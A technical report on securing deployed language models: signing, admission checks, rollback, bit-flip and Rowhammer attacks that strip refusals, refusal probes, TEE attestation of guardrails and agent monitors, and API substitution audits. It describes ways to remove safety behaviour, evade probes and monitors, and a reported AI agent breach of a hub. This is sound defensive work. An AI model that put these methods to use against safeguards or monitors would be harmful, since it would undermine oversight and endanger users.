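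*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on nine models, with attack success of up to 100%. Hugging Face's detection failed here as well, and a language model asked to spot malicious templates caught only a small fraction.

The main attacks in both studies targeted accuracy, links and agents' actions, so the evidence about refusals is less direct. *ChatBug*, an earlier paper that Fogel and colleagues cite, found that a model can comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when the template used in service differs from the one used in training. A careless file conversion could cause this without any attacker. Fogel and colleagues also found that combining a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average, although they tested only one model per family on one benchmark. If a developer relies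 on such a template, replacing it removes part of the protection.

Criminals already use hostile templates. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). That is very few, though a scan can only find the patterns it looks for. In the largest campaign, attackers uploaded models with malware hidden at the end of the file, then later rewrote the templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the malware. Inspecting the templates on the day of upload would have missed the attack.

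A supplier that records the hash of the version it inspected would reject the rewritten file. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the developer's original, but they warn that companies often customise templates for good reasons, so the comparison would raise many false alarms. Signing the customised template avoids most of them, because the server then compares its copy with the version the supplier approved.

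### From a signed file to a signed history

CoSAI treats a signature as a way of making a claim under one's own name. The claim may be about *integrity* ("these are the files I released"), *provenance* ("I made this model from these inputs by this process") or some other *property* ("this model scored 97% on this test"). Its three *maturity levels* describe how much of this an organisation does:

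- **Level 1:** A signature binds the model's files to their creator.
- **Level 2:** Signatures also link a model to the things it came from, such as the base model behind a fine-tuned version.
- **Level 3:** Signed, structured records describe how the model was made, its properties and its compliance status, and software enforces rules about them.

At level 1, the supplier can confirm that its files came from the developer. Level 2 would let it trace a compressed copy back to the original. It would need level 3 to get a signed refusal rate for the exact files it runs.

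The provenance part borrows from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for ordinary software. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program produces a record of the source code, the inputs and the build process. At higher levels, a hosted service must sign this record, and developers' build scripts must not be able to forge it. For a model, the inputs include datasets, training code, machine-learning frameworks and often an earlier model.

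The analogy with software is imperfect because an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the published file. Retraining a large model is very expensive and usually would not give identical weights, so outsiders have to rely on the training platform's record of what happened. Google's case for signing likewise depends on the training infrastructure being uncompromised.

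### Refusing to load

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an *admission check* between the outside world and a company's trusted servers. A model must come with *release claims*, which include its name, version and hash, its file format, whether it contains code, the results of security scans and a summary of evaluations. It must also come with *training claims* about data, code and settings. The check can allow the model, block it or quarantine it until a person reviews it, and it records the decision.

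For the laboratory supplier, a sensible policy might be to load a model only if:

- the expected developer signed it;
- every file in the folder appears in the manifest, with a matching hash;
- the supplier's safety team has signed a refusal result for the same set of hashes;
- the version is on the current approved list.

The check has to fail closed. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete the existing one, so a server that accepts unsigned models gains very little from checking the signed ones. Tan and colleagues would quarantine a model with insufficient evidence. That is a reasonable compromise when the model is new to the company, but a production server should refuse to load any model that lacks sufficient evidence.

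*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and has no experimental results yet. It sets out plans to measure delays, false alarms and how often staff grant exceptions. The exception rate may be the most revealing of these, since people who can't get their work done through the check will look for a way around it. The supplier also has to make sure the deployment account cannot change the approved list or the name of the expected signer.

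### What the signer has not promised

A valid signature on a model's files is no evidence that the model is safe, cleanly trained or even evaluated. A signature on a refusal test result shows only that a particular person or team claims to have measured it. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust its author less in future, which does not help people who have already relied on the claim.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The people who made these models could validly sign all of them.

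### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it is the first major hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub, automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Authors keep using the same upload tools, so they avoid the extra work that is the most obvious reason not to sign.

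The available figures for Hugging Face are old and cover signed commits (individual changes to a repository) rather than OMS signatures. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders generally had to trust the site's own label. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for OMS signatures. The hub held more than 3 million models by September 2026, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The planned purchase could spread NVIDIA's signing practice to many more models, but for now a supplier that insists on signed models will have to exclude a great many.

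Signing at upload is convenient, but it cannot show that the uploaded files are the ones that came out of training. The hub also vouches for the uploader's identity, so users have to trust the hub. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that an AI agent breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure. If a hub signs for its users, an intruder with enough access might be able to obtain signatures in their names. If developers instead sign on their own machines, under an identity the hub does not control, their signatures would still be trustworthy after such a breach.

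### Lookalike publishers

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in the repository "openai/privacy-filter". On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer identified malware in another repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a program that stole information from Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled access to it.

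A signature requirement alone would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker could have signed the fake model under the name Open-OSS. When users verify a Sigstore signature with the OMS tool, they enter the identity they expect. They need to get that identity from somewhere other than the model's page, such as the developer's own website. A badge that only reads "signed" could make a lookalike more convincing, so hubs should display the signer's name beside it.

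### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief can keep using a stolen long-lived key until every user stops trusting it. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example, but those attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company's own process then signed the result. Short-lived certificates would not have helped, because the signing system was working normally on software that was already compromised.

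*Revocation* means telling users to stop accepting a key or certificate. If the developer revokes a bare key, the genuine models it signed earlier fail the check too. The supplier wants to keep accepting signatures from before the theft, but without an independent record of when each signature was made, the thief can backdate new signatures. Sigstore's log provides such a record, so the supplier can reject everything signed after a given moment.

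Short-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation but don't remove it. If someone takes over a developer's account for an hour and signs a poisoned model, the certificate soon expires, but the signature still verifies. The supplier therefore needs a list of rejected hashes, which its servers have to check before loading a model. The same list can block a model that the developer signed in good faith and later found to be dangerous.

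### Rollback to a weaker version

Suppose version 1 of the assistant's model gave usable answers to 60 of the 2,000 nerve agent test requests, and version 3 to only four. The developer signed both versions. An intruder who can write to the supplier's disk, but has no signing key, replaces version 3 with version 1 and its original signature. The signature is the developer's and every hash matches, so the server loads the less safe model.

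A dishonest hub could do the same. CoSAI argues, fairly, that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. But the distributor can still hand out an old version, or hide a new one that fixes a known way to bypass the model's refusals.

The simplest defence is for the server to load only models whose hashes the supplier has approved. This also stops lookalikes and most misuse of stolen keys, but someone has to update the approved hashes with every release. Alternatively, the server can record the highest version it has loaded and refuse anything lower. It should keep that number where the intruder cannot reset it, for example in a hardware counter that only goes up. To catch a hidden update, the supplier can put an expiry date on each approval, so that its staff must regularly ask the developer whether a newer version exists. The Update Framework, a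 design for secure software updates, combines version numbers and expiry dates in this way.

Operators sometimes have a good reason to return to an older version of a model, such as when the new one crashes. If the check makes this impossible, somebody will eventually turn the check off during an outage. The supplier can prepare for such cases by running its current refusal tests on one older version and approving it in advance.

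## Keeping weights intact while the model runs

Suppose the laboratory supplier's server verifies the model's signature at nine, copies the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) and starts answering questions. An hour later the signature still verifies, but it covers only the files on disk. The replies come from the copy in memory, which nobody has checked since nine. Security engineers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*, and it lasts until the server restarts, which may be a month later.

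A shorter gap occurs during loading if the server hashes a file and then reopens it to load it, because an intruder can replace the file between the two steps. The server can close this gap by hashing the same bytes it loads into memory. Changes after loading need other defences, and how much effort to put into them depends on how small a change can remove refusals and who could make it.

### How little has to change

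Changing a few bits in a model's weights can remove most of its refusals without making the model visibly worse. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) changed 5 to 25 bits in each of ten open models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion weights stored as 16 bits each. The models then gave harmful answers to 80–98% of 159 test requests, according to an automatic classifier. In the smaller Llama 2 model, where 25 bits is about one in every 4.5 billion, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 62.9% after ten changes and to 86.8% after 25.

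The models kept most of their general ability. Average accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks fell by 2.3 percentage points, which an operator could easily miss. Larger models were no harder to break. The Vicuna models, which had the simplest safety training, took 5 to 20 changes to break, and the others took 13 to 25.

These figures apply to an attacker who can change any bit and has a copy of the weights. When the researchers worked from a related model instead, the rate was 70% if the two models differed only in the last stage of training, but under 20% for more distant pairs. Keeping weights secret therefore gives limited protection to a model fine-tuned from a public one.

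Many operators compress models to 8 or 4 bits per weight. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. With up to 25 changes, attacks succeeded on more than 80% of requests at 16 bits, but on less than 50% with 8-bit integers and less than 20% with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Even after 150 changes, attacks on the FP8 models succeeded on less than 65% of requests. Compressing an already altered 16-bit model to 8 bits left it almost as compromised, and converting it to 4 bits undid only part of the damage. A supplier that compresses its own copy should therefore verify the original immediately beforehand.

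In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) altered one *neuron*, a number the model computes on the way to its answer. Across seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, holding that number at a fixed value produced harmful answers to 91.7% of test requests on average. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 8.8 percentage points. A gentler version was almost as effective and lowered scores by only 0.6 points. The stored weights never changed, so a hash of them would still have matched.

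Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, edited weights across much of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights and is the largest model in this line of work. Refusals fell by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected loss of ability. Edits this wide are weak evidence about stray bit errors, but they show that a very large model can still lose many of its refusals without a matching loss of general ability. The model kept refusing some requests under every edit, mainly those involving violence, sexual content or hate.

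In all the experiments above, the researchers made the changes in software. They also used open models, so the figures may not carry over to closed ones.

Safety behaviour can also weaken without an attack. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligned but Fragile* that random noise in the weights and ordinary compression can both weaken it. They propose a short extra stage of training that evaluates the model under small random changes to its weights, and found that a few steps of this training made its safety behaviour more robust. The supplier can't do much about this itself, but it can ask the developer for results from refusal tests on slightly altered weights.

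### Memory faults in real hardware

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. If a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it until a bit flips. This effect is called *Rowhammer*. The program doesn't need permission to write to the neighbouring row, so it can corrupt data that belongs to someone else.

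Researchers had studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. They tested four sections of memory on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found only eight vulnerable bits. But one flip was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%, a drop that an operator would notice quickly.

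Coalson and colleagues then used real memory faults on an A6000 GPU to remove refusals from five language models. The models gave harmful answers to 69–91% of the test requests, and their average accuracy fell by 3.3 points. This is the most direct evidence that the attack works on real hardware. However, it required the attacker's program to share the GPU with the model, the system to use particular memory-management software, and error correction to be off.

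*Error-correcting memory* (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each block of data. On these cards, the extra bits let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three are wrong, the hardware may repair the block incorrectly and pass on corrupted data without a warning.

For about a year, ECC seemed sufficient. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which NVIDIA told customers that turning ECC on mitigated the problem. *GPUBreach* (2026) still assumed that ECC was off. That attack corrupted the tables that control which program can reach which part of GPU memory, in an attempt to take over the whole system.

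*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overcomes ECC. It caused thousands of times more bit flips than the 2025 attack when ECC was off, and about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000 when ECC was on. It also caused one case of silent corruption and gave the researchers full administrator control of the host computer.

| GPU | Flips per gigabyte in *GPUHammer*, ECC off | Flips per gigabyte in *GPUThor*, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
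|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 16 | 114,488 | Attack succeeded |
| RTX A5000 | Not tested | 377,552 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | Not tested | 75,024 | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | Not tested | 72,768 | Not tested |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | None | None | Not tested |
| A100 | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | Not tested | None | Not tested |

The cards without bit flips may be immune, or a better attack may cause flips on them too. On the A6000, reported flips rose from 16 per gigabyte to more than 100,000 in about a year. Neither study tested NVIDIA's H100.

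Lin and colleagues did not test whether a language model would lose its refusals on a card with ECC. Even if ECC prevented this, it would be only mildly reassuring, because an attacker with administrator control does not need to pick out 25 bits and could instead overwrite the weights, switch off the guardrail or change the program that checks for tampering.

### Error correction and isolation

The supplier should still turn ECC on, because it stops every earlier GPU attack. In *GPUHammer*'s tests, it slowed machine-learning work by 3–10% and used about 6% of the memory. Customers who rent GPUs may not have the choice. The cloud provider that supplied three of the four cards in *GPUThor* gave no option to enable it.

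When ECC on these cards detects an error it can't repair, the GPU stops every job and needs a reset. In effect it fails closed, although programs can use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the jobs stop. An attacker can also exploit the shutdown to keep the assistant offline. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day if each recovery takes around 20 minutes.

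The card also counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise in the count is a useful warning. The supplier should raise an alarm early, because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The counter doesn't register silent corruption.

Isolation deals with the problem earlier, by keeping an attacker's programs off the GPU. In all of these hardware attacks, the attacker had to run a program on the GPU, which someone who only types questions into the supplier's assistant cannot do. The supplier can rent whole GPUs instead of sharing them with other customers. If the assistant later gains a tool that runs code, the supplier should also run that code on a different machine from the one that holds the weights.

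Some NVIDIA GPUs can give each customer a separate section of memory, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode assigns each GPU to a single customer. *GPUHammer* argues that either arrangement would block its attack on another customer's data, but leaves testing this to future work.

OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, reports that NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with error monitoring, controls on sharing, and an IOMMU. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. According to the guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. However, Lin and colleagues report that their silent-corruption attack worked with the IOMMU on. The supplier should enable the IOMMU but should not rely on it to make sharing a GPU with strangers safe.

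### Which check catches which fault

Operators can also look for the damage itself. Coalson and colleagues tried several software defences, including one that forces every weight back into its original range before each reply. That one cut harmful answers from 87% to 10%, about the level of the untouched models. But when the attacker knew about the defence and chose changes that stayed within the range, the figure rose to 70%.

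A hash has no such loophole, because any change to the weights alters it. It has other blind spots, as do the alternatives:

| Fault | Error correction | Rehashing the weights | Comparing two copies | Refusal probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flips | Repairs it | Detects it | Detects it | Probably miss it |
| Three bits flip in one block | May miss it | Detects it | Detects it | Detect it if many refusals disappear |
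| An intruder rewrites weights in memory | Misses it | Detects it, unless the intruder controls the check | Detects it if the other copy is intact | Detect it if many refusals disappear |
| The serving software alters the computation | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the replies are compared and the other server is unaffected | Detect it if many refusals disappear |
| Both servers loaded the wrong model | Misses it | Detects it if the reference comes from the approved model | Misses it | Detect it if the wrong model refuses less |

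The case for rehashing, spare copies and refusal probes is based on how they work and on some arithmetic. Coalson and colleagues did not test any of them.

### How often to rehash

As at loading, one pass over 140 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. Let T be the time between the start of one pass and the start of the next. In the worst case, someone alters the first few bytes just after a pass has read them. The next pass reads those bytes T later, but the hash can't be compared until that pass finishes 70 seconds after that, so the change can go undetected for T + 70 seconds.

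| A pass starts every | Longest time a change goes unseen | Share of time spent hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours 1 min 10 s | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 61 min 10 s | 1.9% |
| 10 minutes | 11 min 10 s | 12% |
| 70 seconds | 2 min 20 s | 100% |

If the assistant sends two replies a second, hourly passes could let through 7,340 replies from an altered model. Ten-minute passes reduce this to 1,340 but require about six times as much hashing. A model this large has to be split across several GPUs anyway, so the GPUs can hash their shares in parallel. Four GPUs with 35 GB each could finish in 17.5 seconds if each hashes 2 GB per second.

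The check has to read the weights in GPU memory, since rehashing the file on disk would only repeat the nine o'clock check. The serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, so the server needs to compute its reference hash from memory straight after a verified load. Checks should also start at irregular times, because an intruder who can write to memory could otherwise restore the original weights just before each one.

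An intruder with administrator control could make the server report the old hash. A separate machine can make this harder by sending a fresh random number for the server to include in each hash, but the intruder could still compute the correct hash from an unmodified copy of the weights on disk. This is one reason to run the check in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates code from the rest of the machine.

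When a hash does not match, the server should stop answering and reload the model from a verified file. Staff then need to review every reply since the last matching hash. The supplier could also reload the model every night, because reloading clears bit flips in memory. An undetected change would then last at most a day, but the reload would erase the evidence of it.

### Redundant copies

A second copy of the weights doubles the memory to 280 GB. If the two copies differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the supplier needs a third copy or a trusted hash to tell which. A company that already runs several identical servers can compare hashes of their weights with very little overhead, and an intruder would have to alter every copy in the same way to escape notice.

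Sending each question to two servers and comparing the replies doubles the computing needed. It can catch faults outside the weights, such as the altered neuron in the experiment by Kazemi and colleagues. But servers that are working correctly can word their answers differently because of small rounding differences, so it makes more sense to compare whether each server refused. Either comparison fails if one administrator account controls all the servers.

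### Refusal probes and narrow changes

A *refusal probe* is a harmful request that the intact model is known to refuse. The supplier sends these regularly through the normal route and raises an alarm if the model answers one. The supplier has to bypass the guardrail for these probes, or at least record its decisions separately, because the guardrail could otherwise block the harmful answer and hide the model's failure.

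Probes are good at detecting a general loss of refusals, whatever caused it. If an altered model complies with 87% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses both of two randomly chosen probes is 0.13², or about 1.7%.

A narrow change is much harder to find. If it affects only 1% of harmful requests, the chance that 20 random probes all miss it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the supplier would need 299 probes for a 95% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the probes resemble the affected requests. If the change only makes the model discuss nerve agents, probes about fraud or malware won't reveal it, however many the supplier runs.

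The edits to GLM-5.3-Flash weakened refusals least for violence, sexual content and hate, so a probe set made up mostly of those topics would have understated the damage. The supplier should concentrate its probes on dangerous chemistry but include enough other topics to detect a general failure.

An attacker who knows the probes might also choose changes that don't affect the model's answers to them. Coalson and colleagues did not try this, but they saw something similar with a defence that made the model consider the user's intention before replying. The defence cut the rate of harmful answers from 89% to 8%, but the rate returned to 89% once the attacker took the defence into account. Monitoring internal signals may not solve this either. In the one model where the researchers measured it, the signal associated with refusal stayed close to normal after the attack, even though the model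 was answering harmful requests.

The supplier can make probes harder to anticipate by testing several thousand in advance, keeping them secret and drawing a different random batch each time. The probes should look like ordinary customer messages and come from ordinary accounts, because software that recognises a probe could send it to a clean copy of the model.

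## Proving which model and guardrail produced a response

Suppose the laboratory supplier stops running its own model and rents one from a vendor that promises to screen every reply with a named guardrail. The supplier can no longer hash the weights or inspect the guardrail's settings. It sees only the text of each reply, and a refusal from a cheaper substitute model looks much like one from the model it evaluated.

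Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the two could also swap the model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

The vendor could sign a receipt for each reply, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the signer would be the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. The supplier needs evidence that the vendor cannot fake.

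### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps even the machine's operating system and administrators away from the code inside it, and remote attestation lets a distant user check what that code is. For one question from the supplier, attestation works like this:

1. The vendor publishes the program that will handle questions. Anyone can compute its *reference value*, a hash of the program and its settings.
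2. When the vendor starts the program in a TEE, the hardware computes its own hash of what it loaded, called the *measurement*.
3. The supplier sends its question with a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before.
4. The program produces a reply and computes a hash of the question, the nonce and the reply together.
5. The hardware signs a short document containing the measurement and that hash. It uses a key that the vendor cannot read, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for the key.
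6. The supplier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the reference value, and recomputes the hash from the nonce and the text it sent and received.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to check: the signature, the measurement and the nonce. Without the signature, the vendor could write the document itself. Without a reference value to compare the measurement with, the supplier would learn only that some program ran in a genuine TEE. Without the nonce, the vendor could answer a repeated question with an old reply and its old document.

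The measurement describes the program at launch. Weights often load later, so the program has to hash them and include the result in the signed document. If a Rowhammer fault then corrupts the weights in memory, neither the measurement nor the weight hash changes, so the vendor still needs to recheck the weights there.

### A guardrail that users can check

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a developer who wants to prove that an agent's replies pass through a guardrail while keeping the agent secret. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls go through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper at launch, but does not measure the private agent and system prompt that the developer loads afterwards. A user can therefore verify the guardrail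 without seeing the prompt.

The researchers built a working version on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a commercial TEE, and connected it to a bot on the messaging service Telegram. They then tampered with it in three ways:

| Tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
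| Changing the reply shown to the user | The hash did not match | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the researchers connected the checks correctly. Hashes and signatures should catch every change of this sort. The tests did not include an attacker who tries to get around the checks.

The guardrail and the agent took 25–38% longer inside the TEE than on an ordinary server. For example, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for unsafe content, took 547 milliseconds to return a verdict instead of 421. Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, and the user could verify it in five milliseconds. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the ordinary server's $0.0104, but only because the ordinary server was tiny. At about $140 a month, it would be a minor expense for most companies.

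The guardrail's accuracy is a much bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of real chatbot conversations, so the rest would have reached users with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues rightly warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety.

The proof also does not show which model weights were used, because outside companies ran both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 in the experiments. The attested program fixes which service it contacts and can check that it reached the real one, so the user has proof that the program asked for a verdict from a service offered as Llama Guard 3. To prove which guardrail weights the service used, the developer could run that model in a TEE too.

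Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also search offline for wording that gets past it and then put those instructions in the private agent. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail entirely, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts that cannot execute. Their design also allows a version that hashes only the reply. The supplier should reject that version because a developer could reuse a screened reply as the answer to a different question.

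The Telegram bot supplies the proof when a user asks. Most people will never ask, and a developer could serve them from a second copy with no guardrail. Software that checks the proof for every reply, and blocks any reply that lacks one, would prevent this.

### Attesting an agent's whole run

An agent may take dozens of actions between receiving a question and giving its final reply. Suppose a chemist asks the supplier's agent to reorder five litres of acetone, and a web page the agent reads contains hidden instructions to order something else. A proof that covers only the final message would not show what the agent ordered.

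Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, attest the run as a whole. They designed the system for the "regulatory sandboxes" in which the EU's AI Act lets companies test AI under supervision. It runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with TEEs, and divides the work between three components:

- A *planner* model reads the user's request before anyone else's text can influence it. It writes a policy that lists the expected tool calls in order, the requests each tool may make to the operating system, the regulations that apply and the conditions for stopping.
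- An *executor* model carries out the plan and reads the outside content.
- A *reference monitor* compares each action with the next one in the policy. If the tool, its parameters or its position in the sequence differs, the monitor blocks the action.

The monitor records each action and verdict, and hashes that identify the planner, the executor and the model that judges compliance with regulations. One hardware signature covers a summary of the whole record. A regulator can then check offline that the policy came from the user's request, that the stated models ran, and that the monitor checked every action. In the acetone example, the planned and injected orders have different hashes, so the monitor would block the injected order and record the attempt.

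Using exact comparisons, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that followed it, with each of three executor models. Applying regulations takes judgement, so a language model decided whether each disclosure of personal data was lawful. Depending on the executor, it blocked 82–100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed 90–96% of the lawful ones.

Unauthorised requests to the operating system were harder to stop, because a tool can make them from inside its own code, where the monitor cannot detect them. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74 and Linux's built-in filters stopped the rest. However, the hardware signature shows only which filters the policy called for, not that they were installed. Duddu and colleagues leave fixing this to future work.

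All this added less than 1% to the running time. Running the models in a TEE adds separate overhead, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

KNOX achieves its perfect scores by being rigid. If the acetone is out of stock and the agent tries a second warehouse, the monitor blocks the action even though it is sensible. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a test environment, where the share of blocked actions is useful to a regulator. A company with customers waiting would find it harder to accept. The tools in their experiments returned placeholder results, so the tests do not show how often real results would force an agent to depart from its plan.

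KNOX also assumes that attacks come from outside content. If the customer wants to make a nerve agent, the planner may write a policy for making it, and the monitor will enforce that policy. KNOX therefore does not replace refusals or guardrails.

### Attaching a safety score to each answer

The supplier also wants to know that the model behind each answer is the one that passed its safety tests. *Attestable Audits* describes how to show this with a TEE. The developer sends encrypted weights to the TEE and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees what the other sent. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed score in a public log. When a user later asks the model a question, a signed document links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score.

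The prototype was slow because Amazon's TEE had no access to a GPU. A compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The researchers expected TEEs with GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and it could be much lower, judging by the figures for KNOX.

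They also let a developer audit a compressed copy and treat its score as an approximation of the full model's. This is the design's weak point, because the two models may refuse different requests.

Researchers have also used TEEs to produce *property cards*, signed statements about a model's accuracy, fairness or other properties. Some of these statements depend on datasets too large to fit in the TEE. *PAL*M* (2026) handles data on untrusted storage with a hash that the program can build up piece by piece as it samples the data in random order.

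### Services that already use attestation

Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a language model inside an Intel TEE. According to Bicakci, Azure publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Because the policy covers the system prompt, a customer could detect a change like the one someone made to Grok's.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes its server software in a public log. Before sending a request, the user's device automatically checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only a server running logged software can read it. *Attestable Audits* borrows the idea of letting outsiders inspect the exact software.

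Apple built the service mainly for privacy. It also makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so almost the whole dependency chain relies on one company.

### When the vendor owns the machine

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The memory is encrypted, but on the affected systems the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches or redirects the traffic can exploit this. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in a TEE.

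Intel and AMD responded that these products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants of a cloud. It is much less reassuring here, because the supplier wants to check the vendor, and the vendor may own the machine.

Duddu and colleagues exclude physical access from their threat model and write that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defences against these attacks. *Attestable Audits*, which appeared before the three attacks, relied on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out. That now looks optimistic, at least for the Intel and AMD hardware on which its design could also run.

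The supplier should therefore ask where the machine is. If the vendor rents it from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff can't easily attach anything to the memory, and cheating would require help from inside that company. An attestation from a server in the vendor's own building deserves less trust. An auditor can also repeat a test on several makes of TEE, so that forging the result would require breaking all of them. But this puts the secret weights on more kinds of hardware, and breaking any one TEE is enough to leak them.

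### Testing the replies themselves

Some checks need no special hardware. *API-TAIL* uses only the text of the replies, provided the auditor can run the claimed model locally. The auditor measures how improbable each reply is under that model. Honest vendors choose different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and these settings shift the measurements for all the replies together. The method therefore fits a single temperature to the whole batch and counts the replies that are still far too improbable.

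The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services, using 200 requests per audit, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated vendors who used a substitute model for 10% of replies. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time.

In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and the test never caught it at 10% in ordinary use, even with 400 requests. This matters to the supplier because an older release may have weaker refusals.

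As with refusal probes, the auditor must avoid being recognised, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of this older test, set to tolerate honest variation, detected no 10% substitutions with 200 requests. Neither test can show that a particular reply came from the claimed model, and neither checks whether a guardrail ran.

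An auditor who has the model's weights can check individual replies by recomputing them. With *TOPLOC*, the vendor stores a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. The auditor runs the same text through the model and compares the result with the fingerprint. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the method produced no false positives or false negatives, and checking a reply was much faster than generating it. The auditor has to see the conversation as well as the weights, so the method suits a regulator or a trusted outside firm better than a customer.

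Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so auditors usually accept a near match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a vendor could exploit this tolerance to hide messages in the output or run modified software. If the hardware, the software and the number of requests the GPU processed together are on record, the auditor can reproduce the rounding and demand an exact match.

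### Zero-knowledge proofs

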